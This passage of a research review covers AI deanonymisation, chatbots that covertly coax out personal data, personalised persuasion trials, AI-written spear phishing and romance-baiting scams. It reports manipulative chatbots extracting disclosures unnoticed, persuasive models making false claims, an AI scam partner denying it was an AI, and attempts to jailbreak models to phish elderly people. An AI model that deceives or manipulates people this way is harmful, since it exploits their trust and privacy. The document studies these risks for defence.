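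To measure accuracy, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models identified 47% to 48% of these people. High-confidence guesses from the six strongest set-ups were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could discard most of the bad guesses without checking them. Two of the five best models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest, probably because professors' publications are indexed online, while actors share each credit with a cast.

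Models have improved quickly at this. On 143 of the interviews that at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) identified the person in 42% with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) did so in 95%. The gap between the 3.4% and the 48% is probably due more to the people than to the models, since Wen and Li based the artificial interviews on people with a public presence.

Language models can recognise some writers without any search. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the author of text she had never published, some of it from her school days. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), 150 words were enough, and the writer Tom Chivers got the same result with part of one of his books. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reports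 that Claude identified him too, although he considers himself a very minor internet writer.

These informal trials don't show how often the model would credit a stranger's text to a well-known writer. Semafor notes that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their own names, and Stevens found that it failed to recognise another blogger from much shorter passages. For now the method is a greater threat to columnists and bloggers than to someone like the nurse.

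### Chatbots that get people to talk

Deanonymisation depends on what the target has already written, but a chatbot can ask for the missing details. Staab and colleagues tested this alongside their Reddit study, using simulated users because they thought an experiment on real people would raise serious ethical concerns. One copy of GPT-4 posed as a friendly conversation partner with a hidden task of finding out where the user lived, their age and their sex. Another copy played the user, who was one of 20 invented people, and had instructions not to reveal those facts.

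Over 224 conversations, Staab and colleagues found that the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time: 60.3% for location, 67.9% for sex and 49.6% for age. The location result is the most striking, since a coin toss would get sex right half the time. But the users were simulated and couldn't get bored, become suspicious or leave, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

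In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 participants to one of 12 chatbots, which combined four styles of conversation with three open models. The participants knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

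| Chatbot | Behaviour | Personal data collected | Confirmed false answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | Ordinary conversation | Least | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | Most | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helped first, then asked | About the same as direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Also offered sympathy and relatable stories | Between benign and direct | 4 |

The direct and user-benefit versions of the chatbot collected the most data, more than the friendlier reciprocal version, but they also made people uneasy. Participants showed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct version, and one said it felt like an interrogation. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version, and participants trusted it about as much as the benign one. All three data-seeking versions asked for personal details at similar rates, so the differences came from how they asked.

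The most dangerous version depends on what the attacker needs. Someone collecting names and ages in bulk might prefer the direct approach and accept some false answers. Someone planning a long deception needs true answers and a target who comes back, which favours the reciprocal chatbot. However, the evidence on truthfulness is limited, because the last column covers only 40 false answers, which the researchers confirmed by comparing a sample of conversations with participants' registered details or by spotting obvious inventions.

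Zhan and colleagues also tried a web form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal information. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on it, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a data-seeking chatbot. Some of the gap may come from the setting, because people can easily skip an optional form but had been asked to hold a conversation. Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, which are less sensitive than income or health. They were experienced paid volunteers using a university's chatbot for a few minutes, so they may have felt safer than they would with a stranger's app.

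In *Power of Words*, a smaller follow-up, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could covertly obtain one particular kind of information from 84 people while helping them with an ordinary task. The version that adapted its approach to each user succeeded 73.3% of the time. Overall, persuasive strategies raised targeted disclosure by 205.4% compared with equally discreet chatbots that used none. Participants did not notice the manipulation and rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 84 people were spread over three models and three settings, but the favourable ratings agree with what Zhan and colleagues found for the reciprocal version.

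### Stored conversations

An attacker who gets hold of someone's old chats can find personal information without asking them anything. As noted earlier, about a third of the ChatGPT messages in one large collection contain such information. Zaman and Garimella report that the typical user first discloses some within the first 14% of their history, so even a partial log is likely to contain it. Companies share chat logs with researchers, prepare them for advertising and keep them under court orders, and some logs end up in public datasets.

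People reveal more personal information to a chatbot when they treat it as a companion. Karnam and colleagues found such information in more than 35% of these exchanges with ChatGPT, compared with 18% to 20% when it acted as an adviser or assistant. Family or friends came up in 12.8% of all exchanges, and health in 11.7%. These details could help someone pose as a relative or frighten a target about an illness.

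A conversation also builds up more detail than a search history. Ko and colleagues give the example of knee pain. Typing those words into a search engine reveals almost nothing about the user, but a chatbot asks how the injury happened, and the user may explain when, where and during which sport. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes a model that correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one conversation, though this was the most extreme case in the paper and doesn't indicate what a typical conversation reveals.

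Ko and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify people from such traces. Given 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked, it identified one person. The researchers could confirm the answer because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 people. The agent also identified 10 people from 40 search histories that AOL, an internet company, had released in 2006. The researchers had picked those 40 because the searches kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, so the one-in-four success rate does not apply to search histories in general. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches in it about debt, divorce or illness.

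### What changes when a name costs a few dollars

A skilled investigator could already do most of this. Lermen and colleagues say that their models rely on clues a human would also recognise, and that the main change is the cost.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of the size of that change. Running the agent on 1,000 profiles costs $1,000 to $4,000 and produces 67 correct names, or about $15 to $60 per name. An equally successful human investigator who spent three hours on each profile at $20 an hour would cost $60,000, or about $900 per correct name. The three hours are a guess, but any plausible figure leaves a large gap.

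If identifying each person cost $900, an attacker would look only for people who are rich, famous or important to him. At $15 to $60, it can be profitable to look for someone with ordinary savings, or someone who has posted anonymously about an illness or an affair and might pay to keep it quiet. Piper gives the example of a worker who leaves a detailed anonymous review of a former employer. Conversation also costs less than it used to. Two of the three models that Zhan and colleagues used were small enough to run without a server, and one program can talk to many people at once, which a human con artist can't.

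Cost matters less when the attacker is targeting one particular person. A government hunting a dissident would have paid for the hours of work anyway. An abusive former partner might have had the time but not the skill, so the more important change for him is that he no longer needs the skill.

When identifying people takes little effort, an attacker also loses little by getting some of them wrong. A fraudster with 141 names can write to all of them, even though 74 are wrong. If he publishes the names instead, 74 people have to answer for things they never wrote. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose a different answer, it named another specific person 82% of the time.

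## Whether knowing the target makes persuasion stronger

In most experiments so far, personal information about the target has made AI persuasion only slightly stronger, and in some it has made no detectable difference. An attacker who knows someone's age, job and temperament can tailor his message to them, but this does not guarantee that they will be more likely to do what he wants.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

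Experiments on AI persuasion can compare:

- a tailored AI message with a generic AI message, which shows what knowing the target adds
- a tailored AI message with a human's message, which mixes the value of the information with the model's general skill
- any AI message with no message, which shows whether AI persuasion works at all.

Suppose a human's message raises support for a policy by 5 points, while an AI message raises it by 8 points whether or not it is tailored. The tailored AI message then does 3 points better than the human's message and 8 points better than no message, even though the tailoring added nothing.

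Researchers sometimes mix these comparisons up. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) states that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a persuader who has no personal data. But the figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which compared GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites another example, a trial in which people gave more to charity after a personalised chat than after a non-personalised chat about an unrelated topic, so the two groups differed in topic as well as tailoring.

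### How persuasive AI is without personal information

AI can change political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each person discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Without personalisation, the conversations moved opinion by 8.5 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

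It is less clear whether AI persuades better than people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The results varied widely between studies, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7. Only one of the 12 estimates involved personalised messages, so the average provides almost no evidence about the effect of tailoring.

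Newer models may now outperform human writers, at least in advertising. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues showed 800 people pairs of untailored phone advertisements, one by humans and one by AI, and 59.1% preferred the AI version. The advantage was largest for appeals to authority (63.0%) and disappeared for appeals to scarcity, such as limited-time offers (51.5%).

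### Tailored against generic messages

Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the United States debate either GPT-4 or another person online for ten minutes. Half of the opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, taken from a survey. Participants rated their agreement with the topic from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The odds of higher agreement with the opponent were 81.2% greater when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data than when it was a human without it. Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties, not that 81% more people changed their minds. Without personal data, GPT-4 had 21.9% greater odds than the human, a difference that could be due to chance. Personal data therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 48.7% (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487).

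The original paper reported this last difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction*, by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, reported a calculation error and revised the P value to 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have made no difference or may have more than doubled the odds. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to tell which. Human opponents who saw the same data did no better than those who did not.

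A larger experiment on single messages found no benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues for 8,587 Americans. Some people received a generic message, some received one tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, such as age, religion and party, and others received one tailored to attributes they did not have.

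| Message | Rise in support compared with no message |
| --- | --- |
| Generic | 6.20 points |
| Tailored to correct attributes | 4.83 points |
| Tailored to wrong attributes | 3.12 points |

In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, the generic message was the most persuasive, although its lead over the correctly tailored one could be due to chance. Tailoring messages to more attributes did not clearly help. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that these results don't prove AI personalisation ineffective, since they tested only one model with one approach.

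Correct tailoring seems to add 1.71 points compared with their wrongly tailored messages, but to subtract 1.37 points compared with the generic message. Many other experiments compare only matched and mismatched messages, so they can make tailoring look useful when a generic message would have worked just as well.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) mostly compared messages that matched a person's traits with messages that didn't. Across seven experiments with 1,788 people, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personalities, moral values or ways of pursuing goals. Participants tended to prefer the messages that suited their own questionnaire answers, and 20 of the 33 effects were statistically significant. Telling people that an AI had written the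 personality-targeted advertisements did not noticeably weaken the preference.

Their final experiment did compare tailored messages with a generic one. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people based on each person's most distinctive personality trait, which a questionnaire had measured months earlier. For a weekend in Rome, people whose first advertisement was tailored rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated a generic one, and said they would spend $117 more. For Nike trainers, neither difference was significant.

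When the same people compared both Rome advertisements, they rated the tailored one only 0.16 standard deviations higher on average. If the differences in rating follow a bell curve, about 56 people in 100 would prefer the tailored version to the generic one.

Two other studies of personality matching did not include a generic message for comparison. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that people found political advertisements more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness to experience. Meguellati and colleagues had 400 people rate one-line phone advertisements written for readers high in openness or neuroticism. People high in openness rated the AI-written advertisement meant for them 4.14 out of 5, while other people rated it 3.71, but open people may simply like new phones more. Matching did not help for neuroticism, and the AI-written versions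 were about as popular as the human-written ones.

Caffier and colleagues measured actual donations in two experiments, with 658 and 642 people. Participants read six short charity appeals and could keep a 10-cent bonus or give some of it away. AI-written appeals raised slightly more than human-written ones in both experiments. Tailoring appeals correctly to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity increased donations only in the second experiment, while tailoring them wrongly reduced donations only in the first.

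Hackenburg and colleagues have by far the most precise estimate. They gave models each person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and also trained models on such information plus nine demographic and political facts. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the 8.5-point effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

| Experiment | Information used | Format | Outcome | Tailored compared with generic AI |
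| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Ten-minute debate | Political or social opinion | 48.7% higher odds, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | One message | Political opinion | 1.37 points lower, possibly chance |
| Matz and colleagues, final experiment | One personality trait | One advertisement | Rating and stated spending | Clear gain for a holiday, none for trainers |
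| Caffier and colleagues | Four demographic and social facts | One short appeal | Gift of a 10-cent bonus | Gain in one experiment of two |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, reasons and demographics | Conversation | Political opinion | 0.43 points higher |

### What adds more than personal information

Hackenburg and colleagues found several changes that mattered more than personalisation.

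| Change | Points added |
| --- | --- |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Asking the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a written message | 2.94 to 3.60 |

The benefit of conversation is not settled. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments, so their result probably deserves more weight.

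The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Asking the model to appeal to people's morals or draw out their personal experiences worked less well than simply asking it to be persuasive. This counts against the idea that a persuader must find someone's psychological weakness, at least in politics.

The extra claims were often wrong. When the researchers asked a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Combining the most persuasive settings moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. But 30% of the claims made with those settings were inaccurate, compared with 16% in a typical conversation.

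The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a side effect of making so many claims so quickly. They are deception only if somebody intends them, but they can still leave the listener with false beliefs.

The result for reply selection may matter most to an attacker. Reply selection made a small open model about as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an attacker would not need access to a leading developer's system.

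### Five days of advice

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but a romance fraud can last months. *Tailored to you* reports a five-day trial in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot had access to earlier sessions in one group, to participants' survey answers in another, and to neither in the control group.

People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and rated it as more competent and useful. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day, or 0.6 points from the first session to the last. The groups that felt most and least close differed by only 0.06 points on average. This suggests that someone who writes every day can build a relationship without knowing much about the target beforehand. But everyone had five sessions and the topic changed daily, so the trial can't separate the effect of repetition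 from that of other differences between the days.

Personalisation seems to have made people less receptive at first. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to follow the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people may have found it intrusive for a new chatbot to seem to know them. That cannot explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on. But both chatbots were instructed to personalise, and the wording of those instructions may have put people off. The gap for the survey group roughly halved by the fifth day.

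The trial also tested whether personalisation makes people accept bad claims. Participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object and could adopt an AI's ideas, some of which were impossible. Neither personalised group accepted more of the impossible ideas than the control group. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was an exploratory result that could easily be chance. People therefore do not seem to become much more gullible when a chatbot knows about them, though this task was very different from judging a false story about a frozen bank account.

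Memory may help a manipulator more by encouraging people to talk. The number of personal details people disclosed grew faster in the memory group, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. The control and memory groups also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group did not. That could matter in a fraud, because a friend's opinion often exposes the lie. However, the trial's chatbots were meant to help, and a chatbot with a hidden goal might use the same information differently.

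### Why the results conflict

Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose an attacker has two messages, and each half of the population responds to them as follows.

| | Message A | Message B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half | 10 points | 6 points |
| Second half | 8 points | 9 points |

In an invented example, sending everyone message A gives an average of 9 points. Sending each person the message that works better on them gives 9.5, so perfect knowledge adds only half a point. If the attacker puts people in the right half only 70% of the time, the average falls to 8.75, which is worse than not tailoring at all. He has to be right 80% of the time to break even. Tailoring can therefore backfire when the attacker's information, or the model's prediction of what suits a group, is poor.

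The subject matters for the same reason. People want different things from a weekend holiday, so an advertisement can stress nightlife for one person and museums for another. But a good argument about sanctions on China may work well on nearly everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ only a little in which political arguments move them. The benefit of targeting also varies among private decisions, since Matz and colleagues found a clear gain for the holiday but not for the trainers.

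All of these experiments used self-reported traits. An attacker usually has to infer them, and in the study by Peters and Matz, personality inferred from Facebook posts correlated about 0.29 with questionnaire scores. In the Rome experiment, the old questionnaire scores correlated 0.88 with new ones. If the benefit of tailoring shrinks in proportion to the correlation, the $117 gain would fall to about $39 (117 × 0.29 ÷ 0.88). Models infer gender, country and education much more accurately than personality, but using demographic facts has not reliably made messages more persuasive.

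Even a chatbot that starts a conversation knowing nothing about a person learns from her replies, so the "generic" version also adapts to its target. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing someone in advance, but not the value of what the model learns about her during the conversation.

The kind of outcome measured also matters, because people can rate a message highly without acting on it. In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each saw one advertisement and one political speech. Matched messages got better ratings but did not significantly change what people said they would pay or donate. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. Caffier and colleagues' use of real money is an improvement, but ten cents is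 too little for more than a few people to think hard about.

Small experiments can also disagree by chance. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, an experiment needs about 53,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 points. Measuring opinions beforehand reduces that number, but most of these experiments were still far too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. They would have detected it only if chance made it look larger than it was.

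### Half a point against one person and against a million

A shift of 0.43 points on an agreement scale does not mean that 0.43% of people change their minds. Suppose answers follow a bell curve centered on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, and anyone above 50 will sign a petition.

| | Average agreement | Share who sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conversation | 50 | 50.0% |
| Generic AI conversation | 58.5 | 63.3% |
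| Personalised AI conversation | 58.93 | 64.0% |

Investigating a single target raises the chance of success by about two-thirds of a percentage point, so an attacker would be better off writing to her again. Across a million people, the same gain produces about 6,500 extra signatures. That could be worthwhile if the information takes almost no money or effort to collect, as it does for an operator whose users supply it themselves.

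The average effect can also be small even if a few people are affected strongly. If personalisation moved one person in 100 by 43 points and nobody else, the average would still be 0.43. That would matter little in an election but a great deal in fraud, where the attacker needs only a few victims. Hackenburg and Margetts found no difference in the effect of targeting by gender, education or party, but targeted messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people. Because they compared several groups, that one difference may be due to chance. Nobody yet knows whether personalisation is much more dangerous for some small group of people.

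### What nobody has tested

None of these trials tailored a harmful request to a person's vulnerability. They used party membership or extraversion, whereas an attacker might use a recent bereavement, a debt or a fear of illness. The neuroticism advertisements came closest. They did not work particularly well on anxious people, but they were advertising a phone, which gives an anxious reader nothing to fear. The participants were also paid volunteers with little at stake, so their behaviour may not predict what someone does when a caller threatens their savings.

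There is almost no evidence on what happens when a model first infers a person's trait and then uses it to persuade them. University of Zurich researchers tried this on Reddit users who had not agreed to take part, and decided not to publish the experiment. *Tailored to you* lists the same gap, because its chatbots were instructed to use what people had stated and not to speculate further.

Personal information may also matter more for making a message believable than for making it persuasive. An attacker who knows where someone banks and her grandson's name can pretend to be the bank or the grandson. Trials of political opinion don't measure this, because participants don't have to be convinced of the speaker's identity. A half-point shift on an opinion scale is therefore a poor guide to whether the target of a phishing or romance scam will trust a false identity.

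## Fraud against individuals: phishing and romance scams

Fraudsters spend more time on some of the four steps of an attack than on others. Spear phishing, which uses a fraudulent message written for one person, compresses the steps. The attacker looks up the target, then sends a single tailored email that asks for a click or a password. In a romance scam, the fraudster spends weeks or months in conversation with the target before anyone mentions money. Both frauds require the target to accept a false identity.

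### Spear phishing with AI

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited around universities. The volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and learned the real purpose afterwards. For two of the four groups, an AI agent looked up each person's work, interests and colleagues online, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, used the results to write an email.

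| Email | Fit to the recipient | Clicked the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary scam email | Slight | 12% |
| Written by human experts | One email for the whole group, offering university research work | 54% |
| Written by AI | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| Written by AI and checked by a human | A separate email for each person | 56% |

The automated background research was accurate and useful for 88% of people. For another 8% it found the right person but little information, and for 4% it found the wrong person. The volunteers were easier to find than strangers would have been, because each had given their university and field when signing up.

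Each group had only about 25 people, so 54% means 13 or 14 clicks. The true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%, so the AI emails could be noticeably better or worse than the experts' email. The AI emails' lead over the ordinary scam email, which got about three clicks, is too large to explain by chance.

However, that lead doesn't show that tailoring works. The ordinary scam email also differed in its wording and its offer, and the experts did as well as the AI while sending everyone in their group the same email. An offer of research work suits almost anybody at a university. Heiding and colleagues expect the experts' email to do worse with a more varied audience.

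Heiding and Lermen then tested older people. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), they sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

The 11% and 54% figures do not show that older people are harder to fool. The older volunteers received emails based on shared templates, with no research into each recipient, and they knew they were in a study about emails. The experiment also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but not that it works better than phishing written by humans.

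### Separating good writing from tailoring

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared generic and tailored emails, written by both people and models, in a much larger experiment. It involved 7,741 people at one university and was part of the university's phishing awareness training.

| Email | Clicked the link |
| --- | --- |
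| Generic, written by a person or by a model | 3.9% |
| Tailored by a model | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a person | 24.2% |

Having a model write the generic email made no real difference to the click rate, but tailoring the email raised it about two and a half times. Personalisation had a far bigger effect here than in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, probably because details about the reader help an email's sender pass for someone the reader would trust.

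Czybik and colleagues also found that people tailored emails much better than models did, whereas Heiding and colleagues found no difference between experts and AI. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Heiding's experts wrote one email for a whole group, while Czybik's human authors wrote to individuals. Czybik and colleagues also ran openly available models on their own computers and gave them little more than an email address and a few search results. A better-equipped attacker would probably get more than 10%.

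Click rates were highest among people with a low to medium amount of public information about them, so more information about a person did not always help.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which details make an email believable. They asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs, had GPT-4o write emails using different amounts of that information, and asked the workers what they would do with each one. Workers said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses to emails that named only their workplace, and in 43.0% when the email also included their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Results for emails with amounts of detail in between were not clearly different from those for emails that named only the workplace.

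Wrong details made the emails less convincing. One participant grew suspicious of an email about lesson plans because their job did not involve any. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so an attacker who has to guess them would make more of these mistakes. This limits the value of attribute inference for phishing. If an attacker's guesses are right 60% of the time, the other 40% will raise suspicion unless the email is vague enough to hide the error.

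Detail also changed what people did when they did not click. Among these responses, choices to report the email fell from 37% to 28%, while choices to delete it rose from 14% to 20%. That could matter in a workplace, since deleting an email does not warn anyone else.

Everyone in this survey knew that the emails were simulated phishing, so the 43% does not predict real clicks. The difference between levels is more informative and agrees with other evidence. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written emails based on public social media posts, and the correlation between personalisation and suspicion was −0.49, meaning that more personalised emails tended to seem less suspicious.

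Even someone who actually clicks a link may still close the page when it asks for a password. None of these experiments tested whether people would enter one.

### The three stages of romance-baiting

In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer builds a friendship or romance with someone and then steers them into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, divide it into three stages:

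1. Hook. Workers contact large numbers of strangers, find out who has money and wants to talk, and drop the rest.
2. Line. Over weeks or months, they write to the target every day, share an invented life story and gradually bring up their supposed success as investors.
3. Sinker. Senior staff take over and persuade the target to invest. The fake platform shows large profits, and the demands for money continue until the target has none left or gives up.

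The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom had been trafficked into guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. Charities and survivor networks helped find the participants, so the sample probably underrepresents people who do this work willingly.

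In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the Hook and Line stages. Roughly 260 people had the job of talking to targets, while about 40 handled the final stage, management, technology and money laundering. That split may not hold for the whole industry, but insiders from other compounds also described junior workers winning targets' trust and then passing them to senior staff.

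These interviews suggest that scammers mostly do not need to know much in advance about a person they will deceive for months. One survivor said workers had to learn a target's age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue, and wanted people with money who seemed lonely, keen to talk and not very sceptical.

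Filtering therefore replaces most of the advance research, but workers still learn a lot about the targets they keep. They also choose identities that are hard to check. Another survivor posed as a woman in the beauty industry because most men would not ask many questions about it. With a well-chosen identity, a worker makes fewer claims that could go wrong, whoever the target is.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said that workers used ChatGPT every day. The insiders said workers routinely used it to improve the tone of messages, translate them, and draft replies based on the chat so far. Short video calls with a swapped face were also routine. Fewer than 35% described more automated methods, such as one worker using a model to answer several targets at once.

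None of the insiders described a compound that had automated the whole Line stage. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. They expected people to keep control of the final stage, where a mistake could waste weeks of work.

### A week with a human and an AI

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could carry out the Line stage. Twenty-two people, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

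Participants trusted the AI more than the human overall (p = 0.007), with a clear difference in emotional trust. The differences in how reliable the two partners seemed could be due to chance. The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install its app (about 10 people in a group of 22), and the human persuaded 18% (about 4).

How convincing those numbers are depends on how many people complied with both the human and the AI. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, then six complied only with the AI and none only with the human. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If nobody complied with both, the split is 10 to 4, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

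The two partners also recommended different apps (a productivity app from the AI and a puzzle app from the human) and gave different reasons for installing them. Some participants may have found a productivity app more useful. This affects the compliance result but not the trust result, so the trust result is more dependable.

The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work. A worker in a scam compound may have months of practice and faces violence for missing a quota. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can win more trust than briefly trained stand-ins, but whether it would outperform real scammers is still unknown. However, the AI ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are well behind current models, so a repeat might well favour the AI more strongly.

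The study did not test the hardest part of the Hook stage, getting a stranger to reply, because participants had already agreed to talk. Another ten people withdrew before the end. They gave reasons unrelated to the study, but those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed the conversations most.

Some participants suspected that their partner was an AI, then believed its denial. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. But participants may have noticed something odd all along and not cared enough to act on it, which would be just as useful to a scammer.

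The AI also made obvious mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself twice, and people readily accepted its excuses. This weakens the argument that one unbelievable claim can end a long deception. But these participants had nothing to lose, and someone about to transfer their savings might be less forgiving.

### Criminal use on record

Reports from AI companies broadly agree with the insiders. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in or near the Cambodian town of Poipet, that the company banned after a lead from WhatsApp. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police, often combining several of these in one approach. Its members used ChatGPT to create false identities, write and translate messages, and make images of forged documents. They also used it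 for office work, including keeping records of workers' debts and fines, which suggests that some of the people sending the messages were themselves victims.

OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned people who had lost thousands of dollars, but the company could not confirm this and does not know the total.

In most recorded cases, people still run the scam and use AI to help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that networks probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used AI for tasks including scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims.

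OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The agency used both an automated chatbot and messages its operators wrote manually with ChatGPT, a combination OpenAI calls unusual. Of these cases, this scam is the closest to the automated Line stage that Gressel and colleagues simulated.

Some evidence comes from outside the company. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists, who separately investigated how scam compounds force abducted people to use language models on scam targets. Heiding and Lermen also cite a 2025 report by Anthropic on its efforts to detect and counter misuse of Claude.

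Company reports can show that a use exists, but not how common it is. A developer sees only what happens on its own service, finds only some of the misuse there and chooses which cases to publish. It can't see criminals who run openly available models on their own computers.

### How much of the loss is due to AI?

Official fraud figures are less precise than they look. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses from complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. It also gives the losses in complaints labelled "AI related".

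| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses labelled AI related | AI-related share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

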